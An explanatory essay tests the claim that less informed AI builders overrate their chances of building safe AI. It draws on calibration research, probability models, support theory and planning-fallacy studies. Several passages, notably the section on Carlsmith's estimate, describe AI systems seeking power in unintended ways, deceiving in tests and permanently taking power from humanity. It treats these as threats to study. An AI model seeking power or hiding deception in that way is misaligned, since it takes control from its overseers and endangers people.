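# Why less informed builders may overestimate their chances of building safe AI

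## The claim, its origin and the terms needed to test it

AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Some AI safety researchers have long argued that the developers who understand the safety problem least will rate their chance of solving it highest. They conclude that the first people to build a highly capable AI system will tend to understand the problem badly. In this argument, a "safe" system is one that does not cause a catastrophe through goals or behaviour its developers did not intend. A "builder" is any person, team or company that decides whether to develop a highly capable AI system.

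Suppose two teams want to build the same system, which could go badly wrong in ten ways. One team knows about all ten, has answers to six, and estimates a 30 percent chance of a safe result. The other team knows about only three, has answers to all three, and estimates a 90 percent chance. The less informed team was careful with the facts it had, but its higher estimate makes it more likely to go ahead.

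### Where the claim comes from

The usual source of the claim is a book chapter, *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky (2008) opens by saying that the greatest danger of AI, "by far", is that "people conclude too early that they understand it". He had already made the argument in a draft (Yudkowsky, 2006), when he could find no major works on the subject to cite.

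AI research had a reputation for making huge promises and failing to keep them. Yudkowsky argued that researchers made these promises because people find it very easy to think they know far more about AI than they do. Most observers concluded from the failures that AI is hard. He agreed, but denied that the difficulty explained why researchers had made the promises. Making a star out of hydrogen is also hard, but astronomers have no reputation for promising stars and failing to deliver them.

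Part of the reason, Yudkowsky thought, is that people predict other minds by imagining themselves in the other's place, even when all they know about a system is that it is "intelligent". People also do not instinctively tell rigorous understanding from good storytelling. A civil engineer can support the claim that a bridge will carry 30 tons with a design and a safety margin, whereas an alchemist had neither for his recipe for gold. Yudkowsky feared that researchers would one day assemble a powerful AI from parts that happened to work, without understanding the whole, and would expect it to be friendly on grounds as vague as the alchemist's. He worried less about ignorance alone, writing that not knowing how to build a friendly AI is not deadly "if you know you don't know".

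The comparison with astronomy is weaker than it looks. Nobody pays astronomers to build stars, whereas AI researchers have had funders and audiences to impress. A promise to a funder is poor evidence of what the person making it believes, so some of the broken promises may have been salesmanship. Yudkowsky described this pressure to impress in a 2008 blog post, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, reporting that among people trying to build human-level AI, anyone who admits to not being ready to write code loses status at once.

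One of the chapter's examples also looks weaker now. Some researchers had hoped early on that layered neural networks would turn out intelligent if trained by backpropagation, a method of adjusting a network's internal settings to reduce its errors. Yudkowsky likened this hope to alchemy. Today's leading AI systems are very large neural networks trained with backpropagation, so the people with vague hopes were closer to the truth about capability than he allowed. This doesn't settle whether vague hopes about safety will also prove right.

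In the blog post, Yudkowsky also applies the claim to himself. He had drawn up proposals for an AI in 1997, and in late 2002 he worked out what they would have done and concluded that the result would have been fatal. He wrote that he had been able to argue for going ahead without knowing the rules only because he was ignorant of them, since a person in that position "cannot model the penalty of ignorance". This is one man's memory of his own mistake, and his career also supports a less flattering reading. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critical post on a forum for effective altruists, argues that he made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at each stage of his career. If so, learning about the safety problem may have changed what he was confident about more than how confident he was.

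### Three claims in one

The argument, as people usually repeat it, runs together three claims:

- (a) Knowing less about the safety problem raises a person's estimate of success.
- (b) People with high estimates are more likely to become builders.
- (c) The resulting error is systematic. Builders' estimates miss in the same direction, so averaging many of them does not remove the error.

The 2008 chapter is mostly about how ignorance affects belief. By 2025 Yudkowsky was also writing about who becomes a builder. *Making Sense of the Death Race* is an essay on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares. It describes a start-up founder's overestimate of the chance of success as unsurprising, because people with such high hopes are more willing than others to attempt a hard problem. This is a selection effect, a pattern that comes from who ends up in a group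 and doesn't require anyone in it to have changed their mind.

Selection can produce overconfident builders even if ignorance does not raise estimates on average. Suppose sixty teams each have a true 30 percent chance of building a safe system. Thirty are well informed, so their estimates are close to the truth. Ten of them estimate 20 percent, ten estimate 30 and ten estimate 40. The other thirty know less, so their estimates vary more. Ten of them estimate 10 percent, ten estimate 30 and ten estimate 50. Both groups' estimates average 30 percent. If teams build only when they put their chances at 45 percent or more, the only builders are the ten less informed teams that estimated 50 percent, and each overestimates its chances by 20 points.

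A survey of all sixty teams would not reveal a problem, because the informed and uninformed teams give the same estimate on average. Surveys of AI researchers can therefore help test whether ignorance raises estimates, but they cannot by themselves show that the people who actually build AI aren't overestimating their chances. The example closely resembles the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for an act to happen too often when any one of several agents can carry it out alone.

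Ignorance could also raise builders' estimates without making them more optimistic than other equally uninformed people. That would happen if their estimates played no part in their decision to join AI companies, and they joined for the pay or because they expected a rival to build the system anyway.

### Calibration and the kinds of overconfidence

Calibration is the match between the probabilities a person states and how often the events happen. If an engineer gives each of fifty projects an 80 percent chance of success and forty succeed, the engineer is well calibrated. If twenty-five succeed, the estimates were 30 points too high. Calibration does not require much knowledge. Someone who knows only that about half of such projects succeed, and who answers "50 percent" every time, will be well calibrated if twenty-five of the fifty succeed. So the claim holds only if less informed builders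 also fail to account for their ignorance in their estimates.

"Overconfidence" is too loose a word for this. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, found that psychologists had used it for three different errors:

- Overestimation is rating one's own performance or chance of success higher than it is. A student who got three quiz questions right and believes the number was five has overestimated.
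- Overplacement is wrongly rating oneself as better than others. A student who expects the best score in the class, when half the class did better, has overplaced.
- Overprecision is being too sure that one's estimate is right. When researchers ask people for a range that they are 90 percent sure contains the length of the Nile, or some other figure, the ranges contain the true figure less than half the time.

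The claim requires that AI builders overestimate their own chances of success. A team can greatly overestimate its chance of a safe result even if it believes that its rivals are more competent. Evidence of one kind of error is also not evidence of another. *Overconfidence*, a chapter of an online text, gives an example: most people believe they drive better than average, but this is no evidence that overconfidence leads executives into disastrous mergers.

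Overprecision is harder to separate from overestimation when people judge "Will our system be safe?", because this is a single question. Moore and Healy point out that the two errors merge when a researcher asks how sure a person is of having got a single question right, since being too sure of the answer then also means rating one's performance too highly.

Overestimation can even occur alongside the opposite of overplacement. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate how well they did but also believe, wrongly, that others did better. On easy tasks, they tend to underestimate how well they did but believe, wrongly, that others did worse. Moore and Healy tested this by giving 82 participants eighteen ten-question quizzes each and offering them money for accurate guesses about the scores. On the hard quizzes, participants scored 0.71 on average and believed they had scored 1.50. On the easy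 ones, they scored 8.86 and believed they had scored 8.64. Their guesses were almost exactly right on quizzes of medium difficulty.

Their explanation does not require vanity or wishful thinking. A quiz-taker starts with an expected score, m. After the quiz she has a gut feeling about her score, y, which is right on average but contains some error. Her best estimate lies between the two:

estimate = w × m + (1 − w) × y

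The weight w is a number between 0 and 1, and it is larger when the gut feeling is less reliable. Suppose she expected to score 5 but scored 1, and her gut feeling is also 1. She estimates 1.8 if she has good information and w is 0.2, but 3.4 if she has poor information and w is 0.6. She overestimates more when she knows less, although in both cases she reasons correctly from the information she has.

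This gives some support to the idea that ignorance raises estimates, but only when the task is harder than people expect. Had the quiz been easy, with a true score of 9, the same two people would have estimated 8.2 and 6.6, and the less informed one would have guessed much too low. If AI builders' beliefs work in a similar way, less informed builders will be too hopeful only if making AI safe is harder than people suppose before they look into it. Yudkowsky is sure that it is, but his critics dispute this. The model also fits builders imperfectly, because the quiz-takers were judging something they had just done, while a builder is forecasting something nobody has done.

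The same reasoning shows how an error could be systematic. All builders face much the same problem. If they all start from the same mistaken idea of how hard it is, they will err in the same direction, and consulting more builders will not correct the error.

### Knowledge of machine learning and knowledge of AI safety

A "less informed" builder here is one who knows fewer of the ways a capable AI system could come to do what its developers never intended, and less of the evidence on each. Such a builder may still be among the best engineers in the world, because someone can know how to make a system capable, including how to train it, on what data and at what cost, without knowing much about AI safety.

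Yudkowsky thought that the relevant knowledge existed but was scattered across decision theory, evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology and several other fields, and that no curriculum had prepared AI researchers to use it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had a similar impression a few years later. In a conversation published by the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011), he said that the AI developers he had talked to "aren't necessarily aware of these issues".

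That observation is now out of date. Yudkowsky and Soares write that almost all the people running the leading AI companies had seen the arguments for danger, and that they know this because they spoke to many of these people beforehand. Someone can hear an argument without understanding it, but the people running these companies are no longer simply unaware.

A fair test of the claim has to measure what people know, for example whether they can explain a known problem, separately from what they conclude. If optimism counted as proof of ignorance, no evidence could count against the claim. Some people who know Yudkowsky's arguments well are more hopeful than he is, though they may be wrong. *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, a long reply by an alignment researcher (someone who works on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend),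 argues that the way humans form values is not very complicated and rests on principles close to those of current deep learning. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a response to the 2025 book, argues that developers could run AI systems equivalent to 10,000 of the most competent and trustworthy researchers at ten times human speed, and set them to work on the alignment problem.

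Knowledge of machine learning also overlaps with knowledge of AI safety. In the deep learning reply, facts about how networks learn serve as evidence about safety, so a machine learning expert who is calm about the risk may sometimes have a reason that a safety specialist has missed.

### Why nobody can score the claim directly

Nobody can check builders' estimates by counting how many of their systems turned out safe, because there is no record of attempts at superhuman AI, a gap Yudkowsky noted in his chapter. Researchers can use past frequencies to put a small yearly probability on an asteroid strike, and a well-confirmed model to rule out some proposed physics disasters, but they have no such frequencies or model for AI.

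It is hard to tell whether any particular builder is overestimating their chances. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong" at between 10 and 25 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is far too low, and compare such figures to a contractor who has never built a bridge quoting a 20 percent chance of trouble. A veteran contractor could back the figure with years of records, but neither Amodei nor his critics have such records to test his estimate against. A single result would not settle the question either, because a builder who gives an 80 percent chance of success and then succeeds may have estimated well or been lucky.

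The gap may never close in the usual way. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, observed that new fields normally start with optimists, who become cynical veterans after repeated failure and warn the next generation. If the first serious failure kills everyone, there will be no veterans to give that warning. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) work on AI, and in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* they replied to critics who say this work will destroy the world. They used the title to criticize the pessimists for making claims that can't be tested.

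The remaining evidence is indirect. It consists of analogies with fields where the outcomes are known, surveys of people who work on AI, and partial outcomes from existing systems. People disagree about how much the partial outcomes are worth as evidence. Yudkowsky expects many of the worst problems to stay hidden until a system is already dangerous, in which case a good record with weaker systems would be little evidence of builders' chances with stronger ones. One reader of *AGI Ruin* replied that many alignment researchers instead expect plenty of early evidence of misbehaviour and a number of smaller disasters before anyone has a system that could end the world. If those researchers are right, builders will get some of the feedback that the bridge contractor had.

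## How unseen requirements inflate an estimate of success

Elementary probability shows how much a team can overestimate its chances when it knows only some of the dangers.

### The product model

Suppose a project succeeds only if n conditions all hold. For a highly capable AI system, one condition might be that its developers can detect deception in tests, and another that the system still behaves well once millions of people are using it. The chance of success is then a product:

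P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here p₁ is the chance that the first condition holds, p₂ the chance that the second holds if the first does, p₃ the chance that the third holds if the first two do, and so on. A builder who knows only k of the conditions multiplies only k probabilities. No probability is greater than 1, so leaving some out cannot lower the estimate, and raises it whenever one of the missing conditions could fail.

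If success requires ten conditions, each with a 0.9 chance of holding once the earlier ones hold, the chance of success is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. A builder who knows of only four would calculate 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Her estimate is nearly double the true figure, even though she has the right probability for each condition she knows of.

A second builder knows the same four conditions but expects to have missed something. She multiplies her estimate by 0.5 to allow for unknown problems and gets 0.33, which is very close to the truth. She knows no more about AI than the first builder, so ignorance alone did not cause the first builder's error. The first builder also assumed her list was complete.

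The allowance is hard to choose. In some fields, builders can base it on past failures. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, a chapter on how people perceive risk, pointed out that about one new dam in 300 failed when its reservoir first filled, yet engineers typically did not calculate a failure probability. An engineer could have used that figure without knowing why any of the dams had failed. AI builders have no such record, so they have to guess, and they can make the allowance too large. With a factor of 0.2 instead of 0.5, the second builder would have estimated 0.13. Ignorance therefore leads to optimism only if people tend to make the allowance too small. Psychologists have tested whether they do, though not with AI builders.

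### Experiments with incomplete lists

A fault tree is a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes. In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed college students a fault tree for a car that will not start. It had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Two more groups saw trees with three of the named branches missing. The researchers asked everyone to imagine 100 delays caused by a car not starting and to say how many each branch would account for. They warned in the instructions that the named branches probably did not cover everything.

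A student who noticed the missing causes would have moved them into "all other problems". The table shows the results when the researchers removed starting, ignition and mischief, and when they repeated the test with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Share of failures put under "all other problems" | Students | Mechanics |
|---|---|---|
| By people who saw the full tree | 7.8% | 6.0% |
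| By people who saw the pruned tree | 14.0% | 21.5% |
| What the pruned-tree figure should have been | 46.8% | 44.1% |

Slovic and colleagues concluded that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people, but their figures allow a more favorable interpretation. The students moved about a sixth of the missing causes into "all other problems", whereas the mechanics moved about two fifths. Only 29 mechanics took part, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports a similar pattern in a later experiment. People who knew more about the subject still failed to adjust fully for missing branches, but they were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less. If this carries over to AI, a less informed builder will list fewer problems and have a weaker sense of how much the list leaves out.

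Dividing up 100 failures does not show how likely people think a failure is, so a second study is more relevant to the claim about builders. People who saw a pruned tree, which listed fewer causes, judged a car's failure to start from any cause to be less likely than people who saw the full tree did. The study compared the groups' answers with each other, not with garage records, so it does not show which group was more accurate.

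Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general account of such results in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of "support", which is roughly how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that A is true and B is not is

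P(A, B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

where s stands for support. Replacing a general description with a list of specific possibilities, which they called unpacking, usually increases its support. Suppose "the system will be safe" has a support of 6 in a builder's mind, and "it will not be safe" has a support of 2. The builder puts the chance of safety at 75 percent. A colleague then spells out three ways the system could turn out unsafe, and the support for "not safe" rises to 4. The estimate falls to 60 percent, even if the builder already knew about all three.

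Doctors show this effect even with diseases they know. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford a short description of a young woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of the doctors estimated the chances of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50 percent on average. The other half saw a list that also named appendicitis and two other diagnoses. They gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69 percent, and their estimate for gastroenteritis was 16 percent, compared with 31 percent in the first group. Hospital doctors all know about appendicitis, so people can leave a problem out of an estimate even when they know about it.

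The wording also affected people's decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues described a woman with a fever and a headache to 148 medical students and asked whether they would order a CAT scan of her head. Twenty percent said yes when the description listed only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, compared with 32 percent when it also listed four more serious possibilities.

A longer list does not always give a better estimate, though. In another experiment, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv considered a man who had just had a heart attack. Each estimated the chance of one of four outcomes, from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. Only one of the four could happen, so the average estimates should have added up to 100 percent. They totaled 164 percent, and all four were higher than the frequencies in the medical literature. Naming an outcome had made it seem more likely than it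 was. In the same way, a long list of possible AI disasters could make readers too pessimistic, and a long list of promising safety methods could make them too hopeful.

A builder's estimate of success can be too high even when it is consistent with their estimate of failure. When there are only two possibilities, people's estimates usually add up to 100 percent, as support theory predicts. A builder who says that a system has a 90 percent chance of being safe will usually also say that it has a 10 percent chance of being unsafe, even if they have forgotten half of the dangers.

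### Not noticing the gaps

Builders will allow for problems they have missed only if they suspect they have missed some. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) found that people are bad at noticing gaps in their understanding of how things work. They asked students to rate how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The students then tried to write a step-by-step explanation of how some of the devices worked, and rated their understanding again. The ratings fell, although nobody had told them anything new. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. Ratings fell less, or not at all, when people rated their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or everyday procedures, so the exercise did not simply make people more modest about everything.

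One suggested explanation for the illusion of understanding is that a person who knows what each part of a device is for can mistake this for knowing how the part works. An AI builder could make the same mistake if they know that a certain kind of training is supposed to make a model honest but can't say how it does so or when it would fail. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), an essay in the philosophy of science, argues that scientists may well have the illusion too.

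These experiments measured how well people thought they understood something, not how likely they thought it was to work. People who find they can't explain a flush toilet still expect it to flush, because they have seen it do so thousands of times. Poor understanding is a reason for doubt mainly when there is no long record of success, as with superhuman AI.

### Fallbacks and linked conditions

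The product model treats learning as the discovery of obstacles, but people who study a problem also discover solutions and fallbacks. Suppose each of the ten conditions has a fallback that works half the time when the first attempt fails. Each condition then holds with probability 0.95, and the project succeeds with probability 0.60. The builder who knew only four conditions and no fallbacks estimated 0.66, which is now only slightly too high. Someone who knew all ten conditions but no fallbacks would estimate 0.35, which is much less accurate. Learning more can therefore make an estimate worse if obstacles are easier to find than ways around them.

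The example also assumed that each condition has a 0.9 chance of holding regardless of how many others hold, but real conditions often share a cause. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that AI safety is a fairly easy problem and each condition has a 0.98 chance of holding, and a 20 percent chance that it is a hard problem and each has a 0.58 chance. Each condition still has a 0.9 chance overall, but the chance that all ten hold is now 0.65, and the chance that the first four hold is 0.76. A builder who overlooks the other six therefore overestimates by 11 points instead of 31. The error is smaller because, if the first four conditions hold, the problem is probably easy and the other six will probably hold too.

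Shared causes of failure make a set of fallbacks less reliable. The Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core. If each had a one in ten chance of failing, and the failures were unrelated, all five would fail together only once in 100,000 times. But the electrical cables that controlled the plant's safety systems ran close together, and Slovic and colleagues describe how a single fire damaged all five systems. An AI builder who counts on several layers of protection faces the same question of whether one event could defeat them all.

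### The multiple stage fallacy

Yudkowsky himself has described an error, which he called the multiple stage fallacy, that can make people who list many requirements too pessimistic. His example was the statistician Nate Silver's forecast, in August 2015, that Donald Trump had a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six stages that Trump would have to get through and given him a 50 percent chance at each. After Trump had passed four, Silver's method implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74 percent.

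Yudkowsky thought that forecasts like this usually go wrong in three ways:

- The forecaster does not properly imagine that the earlier stages have gone well. A Trump who had won four stages was a much stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind at the start.
- The forecaster overlooks other routes to the same result, so that not every stage on the list is really necessary.
- People avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1. If they won't go above 90 percent for any single stage, a long enough list of stages will make anything look unlikely.

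The last error is easy to reproduce in the product model. If someone splits each of the ten conditions into two smaller ones, each half should get a probability of about 0.95, so that the total stays at 0.35. But a cautious person who assigns 0.9 to anything uncertain will multiply twenty 0.9s and get 0.12. The estimate falls by almost two thirds only because the person divided the problem more finely.

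Not everyone accepts that this is a fallacy. Yudkowsky's "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Kaufman replied to Yudkowsky's post that his probabilities already took the earlier stages into account, and that the alternative routes people had suggested to him all seemed much less likely than the main one. He also wanted more examples of how the method had performed before anyone called it a fallacy. One commenter, who had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting competition, recalled that its best forecasters used the method all the time.

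Another commenter defended part of Yudkowsky's criticism. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3 percent chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, the most likely reason might be that cryonics had become large and successful, which would make the later stages more likely to succeed too. The difficulty of making that kind of adjustment for every stage on a long list is a good reason to distrust a product of thirty numbers, but it doesn't show that the builder who multiplied only four of her ten conditions was right to ignore the other six.

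### Carlsmith's estimate of AI risk

The best-known estimate of this kind in AI safety is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070, with catastrophic results. He broke this outcome into six premises and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

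| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building highly capable AI systems that plan and understand power becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Building ones that do not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
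| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities on Carlsmith's list gives a risk of about 5 percent. His list contains requirements for disaster, whereas the builder's contained requirements for success. Adding a stage to Carlsmith's list therefore lowers the estimated risk, and anyone who commits the multiple stage fallacy with it will underestimate that risk.

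Carlsmith himself warned that people struggle to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, that the number of premises may affect the result too much, and that a catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false. For that last reason, he treated his figure as a lower bound and suggested adding a percentage point or two. He also pointed out that using fewer premises can hide how many things have to happen. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. This only weakly confirms his first estimate, because he deliberately kept the two sets of numbers consistent.

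Small changes to the premises' probabilities change the total a lot. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points takes the total from 5 to 12 percent. When Carlsmith tried low and high values, his total ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 percent.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's later co-author, replied in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that he agreed the risk was at least 5 percent but thought the figure much too low. The two disagree partly about what it would take to cause a catastrophe. As *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains, the catastrophe Carlsmith describes happens only if six premises are all true, whereas Soares thinks that any one of several things could cause it. On Soares's view, safety therefore needs a long list of conditions to hold,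 as in the product model.

The number of stages explains little of the gap between their estimates. Carlsmith's three-premise version gave a risk of 5 percent. Soares also multiplied three probabilities, 85, 95 and 95 percent, which give a risk of about 77 percent. They disagreed most about how hard it is to build a system that doesn't seek power, and about whether people would contain the systems that do. Both knew the arguments about AI risk very well, so it is hard to explain such a wide gap by saying that one of them overlooked the main problems.

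### When learning should lower an estimate, and when it should raise it

A person who reasons well can't expect new information to move their estimate in a particular direction. If they could, they should move it now. In symbols, for a piece of information that could turn out one way (e) or the other (not e):

P(success) = P(e) × P(success if e) + P(not e) × P(success if not e)

Suppose a builder puts the chance of success at 0.6 and plans to spend a month looking for new problems. She thinks she is equally likely to find a serious one, which would lower her estimate to 0.4, or not to find one, which would raise it to 0.8. The average is still 0.6. If she finds a serious problem and lowers her estimate, that alone does not show that her first estimate was careless.

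Discovering a new requirement should lower a builder's estimate of success if success depends on it, the builder has no good way to meet it, and the builder's allowance for unknown problems did not already cover it. The estimate should rise when the builder finds a second route to the same goal, learns that a feared obstacle does not matter, or gets good evidence that a doubtful condition holds.

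A builder's estimate of success can even rise when she discovers new obstacles. The builder who knew four conditions and allowed a factor of 0.5 for unknown ones estimated 0.33. Suppose a thorough search turns up two more conditions, each with a 0.9 chance of holding, and she has good reason to think few remain undiscovered. She can then raise the factor for unknown conditions from 0.5 to 0.9. Her new estimate is 0.9⁶ × 0.9, or 0.48, although she now knows of two more ways to fail. After the same search, the estimate of the builder who made no allowance would fall from 0.66 to 0.53. If her estimate keeps falling with each discovery, she has good reason to lower it before the next one.

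## The planning fallacy and whether experience cures it

People often fail to make that correction, even after many of their own forecasts have gone wrong in the same direction. *Intuitive Prediction*, a paper from the late 1970s by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, named one form of this error the planning fallacy. People who commit it predict that their own project will go to plan, although they know that most similar projects ran late. This complicates the claim about AI builders, because people who commit the fallacy already have the information that should correct it.

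### The inside view and the outside view

Kahneman and Tversky distinguished two ways of making a forecast. A person who takes the inside view considers the project's steps, who will do them and how long each should take. A person who takes the outside view looks at how similar projects turned out.

In the 1970s Kahneman put together a team to write a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year the team had an outline and a couple of chapters. As Kahneman recalls in *Beware the 'inside view'*, each member wrote down how much longer they thought the book would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how similar teams had done. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished, and that the rest had taken seven to ten years.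 The team carried on and finished eight years later.

Fox's own written estimate had been in the same range as everyone else's. He knew more about such projects than anyone else in the room, but he didn't use that knowledge until somebody asked him about it.

### How students set aside their own past

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) ran the best-known experiments on the planning fallacy, reported in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*. They telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honors thesis and asked each for three forecasts of when they would finish: a best estimate, one if everything went as well as possible, and one if everything went as poorly as possible.

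| | Average days from the call | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| If everything went well | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| If everything went badly | 48.6 | 48.7% |
| Actual time | 55.5 | |

More than half of the students took longer than their own worst-case estimate. The averages understate the delays because they leave out four students who still had not finished two semesters later.

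Students who predicted later finishing times usually did finish later than their classmates, and the correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77. The forecasts were therefore a good guide to the order in which students finished, even though the times themselves were inaccurate. Similarly, an AI company could be right that its system is safer than a rival's and still greatly overestimate how safe both are.

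In a second study, students predicted when they would finish ordinary tasks, such as writing an essay or repairing a bicycle. They were 74 percent sure, on average, of finishing their school projects on time, but finished only 37 percent of them by the predicted date. Buehler and colleagues told only some of the students that they would check the predictions. Both groups were equally optimistic, so the students were probably not just trying to look efficient.

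The researchers asked 78 students to think aloud while making such forecasts. On average, 71 percent of their thoughts were about how the work would go and 3 percent were about what might get in the way. Only 7 percent were about past projects, and nearly all of those were about projects that had gone well. When asked, most students could remember missing a date they had set themselves. But they tended to blame temporary causes specific to that project, and did so more than when they explained a friend's delay.

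A fourth study tested whether reminding people of their past experience would make their predictions more accurate. Each of 123 students had to complete a computer assignment that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. One group only predicted when they would finish, and 29 percent finished by the time they predicted. A second group first described how they had done on similar assignments and were told to keep this in mind. They were still too optimistic, and 38 percent finished by their predicted time. A third group also had to work out when they would finish if they followed their usual pattern, and describe how that might happen. In this group, 60 percent finished by their predicted time, and the average prediction was almost exactly right.

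The exercise made students as likely to guess too late as too early, but it didn't make their individual predictions more accurate. Predictions in all three groups missed by about two days. The exercise would therefore help if AI builders' errors all point the same way, as claimed, but it would help much less with knowing whether a particular builder's estimate is right.

The students would also have predicted badly if they had relied only on their past. They remembered finishing most assignments about a day before the deadline, but they finished this one earlier than that. In the last study, observers who predicted when the students would finish paid more attention to past performance than the students did, and guessed too late. So an outsider who doubts an AI company's plans has an advantage over the people inside it, but may be too pessimistic.

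### Listing the steps

Another explanation for the planning fallacy is that people don't think of all the steps. They would then underestimate how long a task takes, just as a builder who leaves dangers out of the product model underestimates the risk. Justin Kruger and Matt Evans tested this explanation in 2004 by asking people how many days they would need to finish their Christmas shopping. People who first listed everyone they planned to buy a gift for gave longer estimates, according to Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas in *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*.

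Later experiments show that the effect depends on what is on the list. Hadjichristidis and colleagues asked 152 Italian students how long it would take to format a page of text. Students whose description mentioned adding italics and bold type, which is quick, gave shorter estimates than students who saw no list. Huang (2021) had online workers break down a to-do list and found no reduction in the planning fallacy.

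### Overruns in large projects

Building an AI system is more like the major projects that Bent Flyvbjerg studies at the University of Oxford than like writing a student essay. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2013), in *Why Your IT Project Might Be Riskier Than You Think*, examined 1,471 IT projects and found that they cost 27 percent more than planned on average. That average is misleading because one project in six overran its budget by 200 percent on average, and its schedule by almost 70 percent. These figures imply that the other five sixths came in slightly under budget on average.

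A larger sample shows the same pattern. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014. Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2023) later clarified that they had overrun figures for 4,677 of them. Of those 4,677, about 40 percent (1,870) went over budget, and about 11 percent (495) cost more than twice what their planners had expected.

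The overruns roughly follow a power law, so extreme ones are rare but far more common than a bell curve would predict. Flyvbjerg and colleagues think this happens because the parts of an IT system depend on one another. In their simulation, a fault in one component could set off a chain of faults in others and cause a very large overrun.

In these records, most planners set a large enough budget and a minority were wrong by a huge margin, which differs from every planner being a little too hopeful. If AI projects follow this pattern, a builder who has run ten successful projects has learned little about the rare, large failures that matter most.

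Budgets are also poor evidence of what planners believed. Buehler and colleagues point out that the promoters of a large scheme may understate its cost to get it approved. The thesis students had no such motive, so their forecasts are better evidence of honest error, although their projects were much smaller.

### Are less experienced people more optimistic?

None of this shows that people who know less make worse forecasts. Jørgensen, Bergersen and Liestøl (2019) test this most directly in *Relations between effort estimates, skill indicators, and measured programming skill*. They recruited 104 professional software developers from one company in Poland and one in Ukraine. The developers estimated how long four larger tasks, such as building a web system, and five smaller ones, such as fixing a bug, would take them. They then did the smaller tasks, and the researchers used the results to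 measure their skill.

| Measured skill | Average estimate, larger tasks | Average estimate, smaller tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 43 hours | 278 minutes |
| Second quarter | 95 hours | 143 minutes |
| Third quarter | 107 hours | 128 minutes |
| Highest quarter | 66 hours | 112 minutes |

On the larger tasks, the least skilled developers gave the lowest estimates, although they would probably have needed the most time. This fits the claim about AI builders. But on the smaller tasks, the same developers gave the highest estimates. Most people who solved those tasks needed less than 40 minutes, so everyone's estimates were too high, and those of the least skilled were the furthest off.

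Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that low skill mainly makes an estimate more uncertain. An unskilled developer may fail to see how hard or how easy a task is. This fits the results of Moore and Healy's quizzes, where people overestimated their scores only on the hard ones.

The result for the larger tasks is also weaker than the averages suggest. Nobody in the study built those systems, so the researchers compared the estimates with other people's work. Six companies had earlier built one of the systems, in a median time of 215 hours. The least skilled developers estimated 40 hours for it and the most skilled estimated 58, so both groups were far too low. Developers' skill did not correlate reliably with their estimates on any of the four larger tasks. A client who hires whoever gives the lowest estimate for a large job still runs some risk of choosing a weak programmer.

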